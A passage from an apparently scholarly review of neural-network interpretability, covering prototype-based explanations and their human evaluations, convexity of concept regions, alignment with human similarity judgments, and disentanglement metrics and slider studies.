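Both methods therefore assume that inputs close together in embedding space look alike to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state this assumption as an equivalence: two patches are similar in ProtoPNet's embedding space if and only if they look similar to a human. They reason that when one person explains a decision by pointing to a resemblance, the other understands only if they find the two things similar for the same reasons. If patches are close in the network's embedding space for different reasons, a person would have to interpret the embeddings, which the prototypes were supposed to make unnecessary.

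Explaining a decision by its nearest examples assumes that patches are close in embedding space exactly when they look alike. Some explanations will seem absurd if patches can be close without looking alike. If similar-looking patches can be far apart, someone who understands the explanation will predict matches that do not occur. Hoffmann and colleagues found both kinds of failure.

To test the first, they took correctly classified bird photographs and added noise too faint for people to notice, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They tuned the noise to move a prototype's best match to a different part of the photograph. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head in the original photograph, but matched its stomach with an even higher score after they added the noise. The classifications in their examples stayed correct, so checking only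 the network's answers would not have revealed the change.

They then repeated the attack on 200 photographs for each of two networks, counting it as a success if it moved any of the five best-matching prototypes. It succeeded on 99.5% of photographs for one network and 93.0% for the other. Training on deliberately perturbed images reduced this to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on clean photographs dropped from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. This is strong evidence that embedding similarity does not always match visible similarity, but weaker evidence about everyday use, because ordinary photographs do not contain noise designed to move a match.

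The second experiment is closer to everyday use. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEGs and trained new networks on the mixture. JPEG, a common image format, saves space by discarding detail and leaves faint marks that people barely notice. Such a mixture could easily arise when a dataset combines photographs from two sources.

When the test photographs followed the same pattern of compression, the three networks classified 80% to 82% correctly. On the original, uncompressed photographs, accuracy fell to 45% to 50%. The similarity scores of the best-matching prototypes also dropped sharply without the compression, although the bird looked the same to a person. The networks had learned to use the compression marks as clues to the species, but the explanations still showed a piece of one bird next to a piece of another, so a person would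 naturally conclude that the head or the wing was the reason for the decision.

Compressing random training images from all species restored most of the lost accuracy and made the scores steadier, but did not fully solve the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not dispute that prototypes are often useful. They worry most about medical images, where people can't easily tell that a comparison is wrong.

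Prototypes work better when the misleading clue is visible. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on networks that use prototypical parts, describes a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. One of its prototypes for benign lesions shows a coloured patch that appears only in the photographs of benign lesions. Someone who sees this prototype can recognise the shortcut at once and object to it, but they couldn't do so with a prototype learned from compression marks, because they wouldn't see the marks.

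### Which part of the picture, and which property?

The highlighted rectangle can also be misleading about location, because a single patch embedding in the later layers of an image network may depend on pixels from the whole photograph. A benchmark for this problem disturbs the rest of the picture and measures how much the prototype's score changes. The results suggest that the rectangle is much more reliable in some designs than in others. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly et al., 2024) reports that ProtoPNet's scores changed by 23.7% on this test and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The paper's own network, ProtoViT, builds each prototype from up to four small patches that can shift relative to one another. Its scores changed by 2.9%, and its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.8%.

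Even when the rectangle is in the right place, a person can't tell from it which property matched. Two red throats might match in colour, shape, texture or the boundary between throat and breast. Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property, such as colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds. As with the crop in the football example, a person uses the neighbour to form a guess and then changes the image to test it.

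### What people made of the comparisons

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the first studies of ProtoPNet with people. Its 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, compared two prototype methods with two methods that highlight important regions of a photograph. The participants were not bird experts, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

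The second prototype method, ProtoTree, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each branching point, the network checks the photograph for one prototype. It counts the prototype as present if the similarity score exceeds a threshold, and the result determines which prototype it checks next. The bird model had 511 branching points and checked up to ten prototypes per photograph. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so the researchers simplified the explanations before the main studies.

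Participants rated how similar the matched pieces looked to them. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no linear relationship. The correlation may be low partly because the scores are so close together. In one example from the study, reproduced by Elhadri and colleagues, every score lies between 0.960 and 0.993, and people would find it hard to match such small differences. But a score of 0.96 for two pieces that look different is a problem regardless of the correlation.

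Kim and colleagues correlated ProtoPNet's rankings with people's, with a negative value indicating agreement. They found correlations of −0.25 on one task and −0.52 on another, neither statistically significant. They interpreted this as a gap between the network and people, but the second value suggests moderate agreement, so the result is better described as inconclusive.

The studies also measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who judged ProtoTree's explanations were correct 53.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Guessing alone would produce a result at least that far from 50% about one time in ten. In another version, where participants picked the first step of the explanation they disagreed with, they were correct 52.8% of the time. The same people scored 86.5% on questions about a simple tree, so confusion about decision trees doesn't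 explain these results.

ProtoPNet did somewhat better. Participants who saw its explanations believed 73.2% of its correct predictions, but also more than half of its incorrect ones. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the right one. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with one of the highlighting methods. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. For the prototype methods, this task used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so it did not test whether people could catch mistakes.

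Kim and colleagues did not directly measure whether prototypes help people predict what the network will do. They tested non-experts with simplified explanations, and an ornithologist might notice distinctions that these participants missed. Still, if the likeness were as plain as the phrase "this looks like that" suggests, ProtoTree's similarity scores should have tracked people's ratings much more closely. Four years later, Elhadri and colleagues still list this gap between model and human similarity as unresolved. Other researchers measure it by asking people to pick the odd one out of three pictures instead of rating similarity.

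### Studies with better results

Several later studies look more favourable to prototypes, but they measured different things.

The most impressive results come from asking people how clear they find the explanations. Ma and colleagues showed ten college-educated participants with some knowledge of machine learning explanations from ProtoViT, ProtoPNet and a third prototype network. Participants rated how well they understood the reasoning and how confident they were in that rating, each from 1 to 4, and the researchers multiplied the two. ProtoViT averaged 13.42 out of 16, while the other two networks averaged 5.76 and 8.67. Many participants commented that ProtoPNet's patches were too broad to show which part of the bird mattered. This feedback is useful to designers, but the study did not ask participants to predict the networks' decisions. Hase and Bansal had earlier found no evidence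 that such ratings are associated with correct predictions.

In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) measured both task accuracy and prediction. Their network, ProtoTEx, detects propaganda in sentences from news articles by comparing each sentence with 20 prototypes. It explains each answer by showing the training sentences closest to the five prototypes that most influenced that answer.

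In the task study, participants decided for themselves whether a sentence contained propaganda. Without help, they were right 59% of the time. With the explanations and the network's answer, they were right 84% of the time on sentences where the network was right, but only 26% where it was wrong. When the researchers simulated a network that was right three times in four, participants were right 67% of the time. So people did better with a good enough network, but largely by following it. Better understanding should also have helped them reject its mistakes, but they were far less accurate on those sentences than with no help.

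In the prediction study, participants guessed the network's answer after seeing five examples from the network or five random training sentences. They were right 50% of the time with the network's examples and 43.3% with the random ones. Das and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people predict the network's answers, but they report no significance test for this difference, and other details of the study further weaken their conclusion.

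Participants could answer "definitely", "probably", "probably not", "definitely not" or "I have no idea", and the last option never counted as correct. They chose "I have no idea" 8% of the time with the network's examples and 23.3% of the time with random ones. When they gave any other answer, they were right about 54% of the time (50/92) with the network's examples and about 56% (43.3/76.7) with random ones. The network's examples made people more willing to answer, but there was no sign that they made the answers better. The network labelled half of the 20 sentences as propaganda, so a person who answered every question by flipping a coin would have scored 50% on average.

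The clearest gain in prediction comes from showing more examples for each prototype. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces each of ProtoPNet's prototypes with a ball in the embedding space that usually contains several training patches. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so each represents the prototype equally well. If the patches differ in shape and background but share a shade of blue, a person can work out that the shade is probably what matters.

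For each of ten test photographs, the researchers took the two species that the network ranked as most likely. Participants saw the explanations for both and chose the species they thought the network had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with this method, called ProtoConcepts, compared with 51.5% for ProtoPNet. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003), and ProtoPNet's result was consistent with guessing.

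This study did measure prediction, and it varied how many patches people saw while keeping the basic kind of explanation the same. But people saw explanations of the same photographs they were asked about, and the network computes its answer from the matches in those explanations. A participant could do well by picking the species whose matches looked more convincing, without learning anything that would help with the next photograph. Hase and Bansal's earlier forward test prevented this strategy and showed no gain from prototypes.

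## Convex regions and human judgments of similarity

A list of nearest examples makes sense to a person only if inputs that are close in the embedding space also seem alike to them. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that pieces of bird photographs can be close in that space without looking alike to people. How often this happens depends partly on how people organise concepts, and cognitive science has a geometric theory of that.

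### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, treats concepts as regions of a conceptual space, whose dimensions are the ways people compare things, such as the hue, intensity and brightness of colours. Each object is a point, and similar objects are close together. As Strößner recounts in *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that a property is natural only if its region is convex, meaning that every point between two points in the region is also in the region. The region for "red" is convex because any shade between two reds is red, but the region for "red or green" is not, because yellow lies between them.

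Gärdenfors argues that convex concepts are easier to learn. A learner can average a few examples to get a prototype, remember only that point, and assign each new object to the nearest prototype. This rule always produces convex regions. A point x is nearer to prototype p than to prototype q when

‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖², which simplifies to 2(q − p) · x < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

When we compare the squared distances from x to two prototypes, the ‖x‖² terms cancel, so the boundary between the prototypes' regions is flat. With more prototypes, the region of each prototype p is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex. The nearest-mean rule of neural collapse is this nearest-prototype rule with class means as the prototypes.

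Convexity also helps people generalize, because someone who has heard two dogs called "husky" can extend the word to any dog in between. And it helps people understand each other. In a simple game-theoretic model, a speaker names a shade, a listener guesses which shade it was, and both score higher the closer the guess is. Their stable strategies divide the colours into convex regions around prototypes.

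Hernández-Conde replies in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that none of these reasons requires convexity. Prototypes need only star-shaped regions, in which the straight line from the prototype to any member stays inside the region. A five-pointed star with the prototype at its centre meets this condition but isn't convex, because the line between two neighbouring tips passes outside it. Remembering only the prototypes saves just as much memory whatever shape the regions have.

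Regions can also stop being convex when distances to some prototypes count more than distances to others. Suppose two prototypes lie on a line at 0 and 3, and distances to the prototype at 3 count double. The points 1 and 7 then belong to the prototype at 0, but the point 4 between them belongs to the prototype at 3. Hernández-Conde adds that the evidence for convexity comes mostly from perception, especially colour, and may not apply to other concepts.

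Some researchers have nevertheless applied the theory directly to neural networks. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) models visual concepts in the image network DINO as convex regions and treats certain extreme points as prototypes.

### The last layer is always convex

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) developed ways to measure convexity in trained networks. They also proved that, at the last embedding, the inputs a standard readout assigns to a class always form a convex region.

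The cat and dog network from the first section shows why. The cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 5 for photo A and by 9 for photo B. Because both logits are weighted sums, the cat logit's lead halfway between the two embeddings is the average, 7. Anywhere on the line from A to B, the lead is a weighted average of 5 and 9, so it never drops below zero.

The proof applies both to a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them and to one that has memorised random labels, so convexity at the last layer is no evidence that anyone can understand the decisions. Convexity in earlier layers is a real finding because it is not guaranteed there, since later layers can join separate pieces of the space into a single class.

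### Measuring convexity in earlier layers

Tětková and colleagues used two convexity scores. For the Euclidean score, they took two inputs that the network assigns to the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their embeddings. They ran the rest of the network from each point and counted how many points it assigned to that class.

Real embeddings often lie on curved surfaces, however, and a straight line can leave the surface and pass through places where no real input lands. The graph convexity score follows the data instead:

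1. Collect the embeddings of many inputs at one layer, and label each with the class that the network assigns to it.
2. Link each embedding to its ten nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance.
3. Pick pairs of embeddings from the same class and find the shortest path between them along the links.
4. Ignoring the two endpoints, work out what share of the points on the path belong to the class. A directly linked pair scores 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.
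5. Average the scores over all pairs and classes.

In a small example, four huskies lie at H1 (0, 0), H2 (5, 0), H3 (9, 0) and H4 (14, 0), and two wolves lie at W1 (12, 0) and W2 (12, 1). For simplicity, the graph links each point to its single nearest neighbour instead of its ten nearest. The links are H1–H2, H2–H3, H3–W1, H4–W1 and W1–W2, so every path to H4 goes through a wolf.

| Husky pair | Points between them | Score |
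|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | none | 1 |
| H2 and H3 | none | 1 |
| H1 and H3 | H2 | 1 |
| H3 and H4 | W1 | 0 |
| H2 and H4 | H3, W1 | 0.50 |
| H1 and H4 | H2, H3, W1 | 0.67 |

The huskies average 0.69. The two wolves share a link and score 1, so the layer as a whole scores about 0.85.

Tětková and colleagues applied both scores to networks for photographs, wrist movements, spoken digits, newsgroup posts and images of blood cells. They measured each network after pretraining, which trains it on a large dataset to learn general patterns, and after fine-tuning, which trains it further on a specific set of classes. With random labels, the graph score is about 1/C for C classes. Every network scored well above that, and fine-tuning generally raised the scores. Approximate convexity is therefore common, at least in these five domains.

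The graph score measures convexity only roughly. At the last layer, where the regions are exactly convex, the score was still below 1, in some cases well below. This can happen when the graph connects two groups of examples in a class only through examples of another class, even though a straight line between the groups would stay inside the region.

The graph score also depends on the scale of each coordinate. As with the cat and dog photos in the previous section, rescaling can change the nearest neighbours without changing any decision, and this can change the graph score. Rescaling doesn't affect Euclidean convexity, because it keeps straight lines straight.

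The researchers also tested Gärdenfors's idea that convex concepts are easier to learn. They compared each class's convexity after pretraining with the share of its examples that the network recognised after fine-tuning. The correlations were only 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, though the researchers describe the association as strong. A linear fit using convexity would explain about 5% of the variation in that share between classes.

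The work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), a news article from the Technical University of Denmark, quotes Tětková's hope that such findings lead to machines that think in ways "more comprehensible and aligned with our own". A network's regions would at least have to match human concepts for that to happen, which convexity alone does not ensure.

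### Which one is the odd one out?

Psychologists often measure similarity by showing people three pictures and asking which one is the odd one out. To apply the same test to a network, a researcher computes the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings and treats the picture left out of the most similar pair as the odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which this picture matches a person's choice, and random guessing gives 33.3%.

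Suppose a network embeds a lizard at (2, 1), a fern at (2, 0) and a dog at (0, 1), where the first number measures green, leafy texture and the second indicates whether the thing is an animal.

| Embeddings | Lizard and fern | Lizard and dog | Fern and dog | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 | dog |
| Second number multiplied by 4 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0 | fern |

Most people would presumably choose the fern, so the original embeddings give the wrong answer and the stretched ones give the right answer.

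The standard data for this test come from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, with 4.7 million human choices. People often disagree, since a triplet such as a spoon, a candle and a bicycle has no obvious answer. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement between people at 67.22% and treats it as the ceiling for any network. A network that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

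### Convexity rises while agreement stands still

Dorszewski and colleagues measured graph convexity and odd-one-out accuracy in three families of vision transformers, a common design for image networks. They tested each family in two sizes, before and after fine-tuning on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They measured convexity over 27 broad categories into which people had grouped the THINGS objects. A high score therefore means that the network keeps human categories together, and this measure is closer to what Gärdenfors had in mind than one based on the network's own classes.

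Fine-tuning changed the last layer as follows, in percentage points:

| Network | Change in convexity | Change in odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT base | +16.0 | +6.6 |
| ViT large | +9.6 | +10.0 |
| BEiT base | +44.3 | +1.3 |
| BEiT large | +51.5 | −0.7 |
| data2vec base | +26.1 | −7.4 |
| data2vec large | +14.1 | −6.4 |
| Average | +26.9 | +0.6 |

Fine-tuning raised convexity in every network, but agreement with human similarity judgments rose in three, fell in three and barely changed on average. After fine-tuning, the smaller data2vec network kept human categories fairly well together, with a convexity of about 66%, but had lost nearly all agreement with people about which objects are alike. Its odd-one-out accuracy was about 34%, almost exactly what guessing would give.

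These results are compatible because the two measures depend on different things. Convexity depends on whether other categories interrupt a region. Most odd-one-out triplets contain objects from different categories, so the network's choice depends on which regions are near each other. A network could have convex regions for fruit, vehicles and animals and still place the fruit next to the vehicles.

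The relationship also changed with depth. In the first half of the layers, convexity and agreement correlated at 0.91. In the second half, the correlation was 0.4 for pretrained networks and −0.54 for fine-tuned ones. The 0.91 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rise through those layers, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate. The negative correlation is more informative. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that a network can separate its classes without preserving the similarities between them, and neural collapse, which pushes all classes equally far apart, may be one reason.

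Agreement with people peaked in the middle layers of these networks, but this is not true of all networks. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports the best agreement in the final layer for every convolutional network it tested, and in the middle layers for vision transformers trained on images with text. Comparing a network's similarities with people's may therefore give very different results at different layers.

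### More agreement, same decisions

Dorszewski and colleagues also tried the reverse, training for agreement and measuring what happened to convexity. They left the networks as they were and learned a transformation of the embeddings,

x′ = Wx + b

choosing the matrix W and the vector b so that the similarities of the new embeddings x′ matched people's choices. At the last layer of the pretrained networks, this raised odd-one-out accuracy by 13.7 points on average. Convexity rose in five of the six, by an average of 3.1 points across all six. In the fine-tuned networks, agreement rose by about 14 points, but convexity fell in four of the six and by 2.5 points on average. Training for agreement therefore tends to make pretrained networks slightly more convex, without any general link between the two.

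If the transformation W has an inverse, a readout can undo it exactly, just as it can undo the rescaling of a single coordinate. The network would then make the same decision on every input, although its odd-one-out accuracy could be 14 points higher.

The lizard example works the same way. Suppose the original network decides whether a photo was taken outdoors, with weights (3, −4) and a positive logit meaning yes. The lizard's logit is 6 − 4 = 2. Multiplying the second number in the embedding by 4 and dividing its weight by 4 gives an embedding of (2, 4) and weights of (3, −1), so the logit is still 2. The network now groups the lizard with the dog, as people do, but it still classifies the photo as outdoor because of the leafy texture.

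### Retraining networks on human similarity

Human similarity judgments can have real effects when researchers use them to change the network itself. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) started with a large image network and learned a transformation much like the one above, but fitted it to both people's choices and how divided they were on each triplet. The resulting network, which they call the teacher, matched people on 61.7% of test triplets. They put the ceiling for this agreement at 66.67%, slightly lower than Dorszewski and colleagues' estimate.

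Muttenthaler and colleagues then substituted the teacher for human participants. They used it to sort the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded the probability the teacher gave each answer. Finally, they fine-tuned a range of other image networks until the networks' similarities gave much the same probabilities.

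The new human judgments collected to test the results cover three levels of abstraction. Broad triplets contain pictures of very different things, fine triplets contain pictures from a single category, and boundary triplets contain two pictures from one class and one from another.

| Level | Original networks | Retrained networks | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
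| Fine | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | up to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were at the broad level, where some of the original networks were barely better than guessing. The retrained networks agreed with the majority answer more often than people agreed with each other, which is possible because individual people often disagree with the majority.

The retrained networks' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. On broad triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. One network had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, but after retraining it placed them near other animals.

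The retraining also changed how well the networks performed, unlike a transformation that a readout can undo. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. This is good evidence that a more human-like arrangement of the embedding space helps a network generalise.

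Muttenthaler and colleagues present their method as a step towards "more robust, interpretable" systems, but their results are much weaker evidence about understanding because their experiments measure similarity judgments, response times and accuracy. They also caution that people's judgments are flawed and may differ between cultures, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable.

### Comparing text embeddings with expert categories

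In specialised fields, the relevant similarities may be those that experts recognise. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, tested whether embeddings reflect these similarities, using posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 of them about mental health. They averaged the embeddings of each community's posts and measured the cosine distance between each pair of averages. The embeddings came from two Qwen3 language models of different sizes.

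For comparison, they built an expert-informed table of the symptoms that go with each community. The distance between two communities is 1 minus the fraction of their combined symptoms that both have. If two communities have three symptoms each and share two, there are four symptoms in all, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

Within the 17 mental-health communities, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.541 for the smaller model and 0.628 for the larger one. Fine-tuning the models to recognise which community a post came from raised the correlations to 0.712 and 0.763, even though the training did not use a symptom table. Training on labels can therefore bring an embedding space closer to human categories, though the results for vision transformers were mixed.

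Zhu and colleagues use the 17 communities as their main test because the other 11, which include forums about jokes and personal finance, have no symptoms in the table. Across all 28, a model could score well just by separating mental health from everything else. The topics of the posts also account for part of the match. Controlling for them reduced the correlations on the full set from 0.70–0.79 to 0.42–0.49. The researchers add that membership of an online community is not a diagnosis and that their table leaves out the severity of symptoms.

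Even a perfect match with human judgments would concern averages over many posts. Suppose the model assigns a post to the anxiety community rather than the depression community. A reader who knows the two communities are close can see why the model might confuse them, but cannot tell whether it relied on a description of panic attacks or on slang common in the anxiety forum.

### From similar objects to a single decision

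Embeddings that match human similarity judgments could still improve explanations by nearest examples. If people also see a likeness between the pictures that a network places close together, the comparisons should at least look sensible. They often did not in HIVE, where people's ratings had little relation to ProtoTree's similarity scores. But the THINGS judgments compare whole objects, with one picture for each kind. They show that people find a lizard more like a dog than a fern, but don't cover whether two birds' throats match in colour or in shape, which a bird classifier's decision may depend on.

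The networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained would suit a study of understanding because each can be compared with its original version. Participants could see the nearest examples from either version and then predict that version's answers on new photographs. But the retrained versions are often more accurate, so the test would need equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each version, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

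## Axes that each carry one factor

An embedding space can match human similarity judgments without showing which property of an input decided the outcome. Axes that each track one recognizable property might show this. In the cat and dog network, photo A was classified as a cat because of the first number in its embedding, but nobody knew what the three numbers stood for. If they tracked ear pointedness, snout length and body size, we could say that the network classified the photo as a cat because of the ears.

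In a disentangled representation, each coordinate tracks one factor of variation, meaning one of the independent ways the inputs differ, such as size, colour or position.

### Scoring disentanglement

Researchers can score disentanglement only if they know the true factors, so they mostly use artificial images that a program draws from a list of factor values. One common score is the mutual information gap, or MIG. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing a coordinate reduces the uncertainty about a factor. For each factor, the gap is

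gap = (I₁ − I₂) / H

where I₁ is the information from the coordinate that reveals most about the factor, I₂ is the information from the runner-up, and H is the total uncertainty about the factor. MIG is the average gap over all factors. It reaches 1 when a single coordinate settles each factor and the others reveal nothing about it.

Suppose a program draws circles and squares in black or white, and all four combinations are equally common. Write s = 1 or −1 for the shape and c = 1 or −1 for the colour, so that each factor has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Three possible embeddings score as follows:

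| Embedding | Bits about shape | Bits about colour | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s, c) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| ((s − c)/√2, (s + c)/√2) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| (2s + c, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The second embedding is the first rotated by 45 degrees. Its first number is 0 for half of the images, which gives no information about their shape, and for the other half it determines the shape. On average, it therefore provides half a bit of information about shape. The two numbers together still determine both factors, so the rotation loses no information, but the score drops from 1 to 0.

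The third embedding encodes both factors in one coordinate, yet it gets the maximum MIG score. Because of this flaw in MIG, many studies also report the DCI disentanglement score, which is low when one coordinate is important for predicting several factors. The third embedding's DCI score would be 0.

### A cloud that looks the same from every side

Labels make it easy to check whether axes are readable, but researchers have long hoped that networks would find readable axes without labels. Many start with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short embedding and then rebuilds the input from it. A variational autoencoder also pushes the embeddings of the whole dataset towards a Gaussian cloud, which is densest at the centre and thins out equally in every direction.

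The roundness of the cloud is a problem. In two dimensions, its density at a point z is

p(z) = exp(−‖z‖²/2) / 2π

which depends only on the length of z. A rotation R changes no lengths, so p(Rz) = p(z), and the rotated cloud is identical to the original.

Suppose a network g draws a picture from z, where the first coordinate sets an object's size and the second its brightness. A second network, g′(z) = g(R⁻¹z), undoes the rotation R and then draws as g does. Given random points from the cloud, both networks draw the same pictures equally often. But if R is a rotation by 45 degrees, moving along the first axis of g′ makes the object both larger and darker. So we can't tell from unlabelled pictures, however many we have, which network has the right axes.

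Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this argument in 2019. It covers any cloud whose coordinates are independent, because one can stretch each coordinate until the cloud is Gaussian, rotate it, and undo the stretching. The cloud has the same distribution as before, but every new coordinate depends on all of the old ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting weights and the training settings affected the disentanglement scores more than the choice of method.

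The proof rules out learning the axes from the data and the shape of the cloud alone, but a method's design can still favour some axes. For example, variational autoencoders add noise to each coordinate separately during training, which treats the axes differently from other directions. In practice, they often find axes that are partly readable.

A rotation preserves every distance and cosine, so it leaves the nearest examples unchanged, unlike the rescaling in the section on nearest examples. After the rotation, the axes no longer each carry one factor, but the network can still make the same decisions because the readout can undo it.

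LeJEPA, a method Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025 for training image networks without labels, is designed to arrange embeddings in a round cloud. One part of the training makes the embeddings of different views of a photograph predictable from one another. Another projects the embeddings onto many random directions and penalises projections that do not follow a bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this shape best prepares the embeddings for later tasks that are not known in advance.

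The result challenges the idea that regular geometry helps people understand decisions. The geometry is very regular, since one short formula describes the whole cloud. But the penalty uses random directions, so the coordinate axes have no special role, and the cloud's round shape doesn't show where to look for "size" or "colour". A coordinate might still be readable for some other reason, and labelled examples might reveal a meaningful direction that doesn't line up with any single coordinate.

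### Moving sliders to copy a picture

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people find disentangled axes easier to use. Participants saw two pictures that the same network had drawn from different embeddings, and tried to make the first match the second. Each coordinate of the first embedding had its own slider, and moving a slider redrew the first picture immediately. A participant who knew that one slider controlled size could go straight to it. Participants who had tried for long enough without success could skip to the next picture.

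The study used two artificial datasets. dSprites contains small black-and-white images that vary in shape, rotation, size, horizontal position and vertical position. Sinelines contains curves made by adding a wave to a straight line, and these vary in slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, participants worked with a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a model whose five coordinates were the true factors.

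| Dataset | Model | DCI | MIG | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

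Completion rates rose with disentanglement on both datasets, and the differences between the plain autoencoder and the true factors were significant (p < 0.0001). The researchers split 90 crowd workers across two datasets and three tasks, so only 15 people per dataset used the sliders. Each of them tried all three models, with five pictures per model.

The two variational autoencoders had the same DCI score but differed in how hard workers found them to use. On Sinelines, workers rated the variational autoencoder's difficulty 4.1 out of 7, close to the 4.0 they gave the true factors. On dSprites, they found it nearly as hard as the plain autoencoder. A participant in a small pilot study was confused that two of the dSprites sliders moved the shape diagonally. The coordinates captured position, but along slanted axes, much like the rotated embedding of circles and squares. On Sinelines, slope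 and height each had their own slider.

In a second study, 105 workers, 15 for each of seven models, did the slider task with handwritten digits. Nobody has a list of true factors for handwriting, so the researchers compared training methods instead. With five coordinates, the completion rate was 0.38 for the plain autoencoder, 0.40 for the variational autoencoder and 0.62 for a variant that pushes the coordinates to be statistically independent. It was highest, at 0.73, for a semi-supervised model that had learned from digit labels and offered a separate set of buttons for choosing the digit. Those buttons, which depend on the labels, probably account for part of this model's advantage.

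Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they set a strict threshold for significance. The difference between 0.38 and 0.73 (p = 0.0006) narrowly misses it, but the difference in how far people's pictures were from the target meets it. The researchers also excluded workers who matched none of their seven pictures, which makes the hardest models look easier than they were. With ten coordinates, they kept 88% of the workers who used the semi-supervised model and only 42% of those who used the plain autoencoder, so the reported rates of 0.71 and 0.35 probably understate the true gap.

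### Did people understand the sliders?

A person can complete the slider task without understanding what the sliders do. The screen showed a number for how closely the pictures matched, so people could move each slider until the number stopped rising, then move to the next. Some participants did this with the plain autoencoder, and one said it took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

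Other evidence suggests that people did learn something from the better models. Ten students thought aloud while using three of the digit models and named the sliders if they could. On average, only 20% of them could name a given slider of the plain autoencoder. Everyone named at least one slider of the semi-supervised model, and several independently chose labels such as "rotate" for the same one. The crowd workers also improved most consistently from earlier to later pictures with the true-factor and semi-supervised models, as one would expect if they were learning what the sliders did.

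A more conventional test gave a different result. Participants saw one picture and judged whether one of its hidden coordinates was low, medium or high, using example pictures in which that coordinate varied. No difference between models passed the strict threshold. In one version of the test on Sinelines, people were right 81% of the time with the plain autoencoder and 65% with the true factors, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

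Interviews suggest that people solved this test by matching pictures visually, without considering what the coordinate meant. Some of the true factors were also impossible to judge from still pictures. A shape turned by 1 degree looks almost the same as one turned by 359 degrees, yet the first counts as "low" and the second as "high". Accuracy on rotation and phase fell to near 33%, the rate for guessing. A periodic factor can therefore be harder to read on its own straight axis, and a circle suits it better.

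These are good reasons to distrust the static test, but the argument is partly circular. Ross and colleagues assumed from the start that the true factors were easier to understand, and they judged each test partly by whether its results agreed with that assumption. Their results show that disentangled axes help people manipulate a picture, but they are weaker evidence that such axes help with every kind of understanding.

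The slider task also works only for models that can draw a picture from an embedding. A classifier turns a picture into a label, so a person who changed its embedding would see only the logits change. The study therefore did not test whether separate axes help people predict a classifier's decisions. It also used at most ten coordinates, and Ross and colleagues suspect that a hundred would exceed people's working memory unless only a few mattered at a time.

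### Choosing the axes with labels

A designer who wants readable axes in a classifier can use labelled examples to choose them. Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced a method for this in 2020, called concept whitening. It replaces one of the standard normalisation steps in an image classifier with two operations:

1. Shift, stretch and mix the coordinates of the layer until each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. This is whitening.
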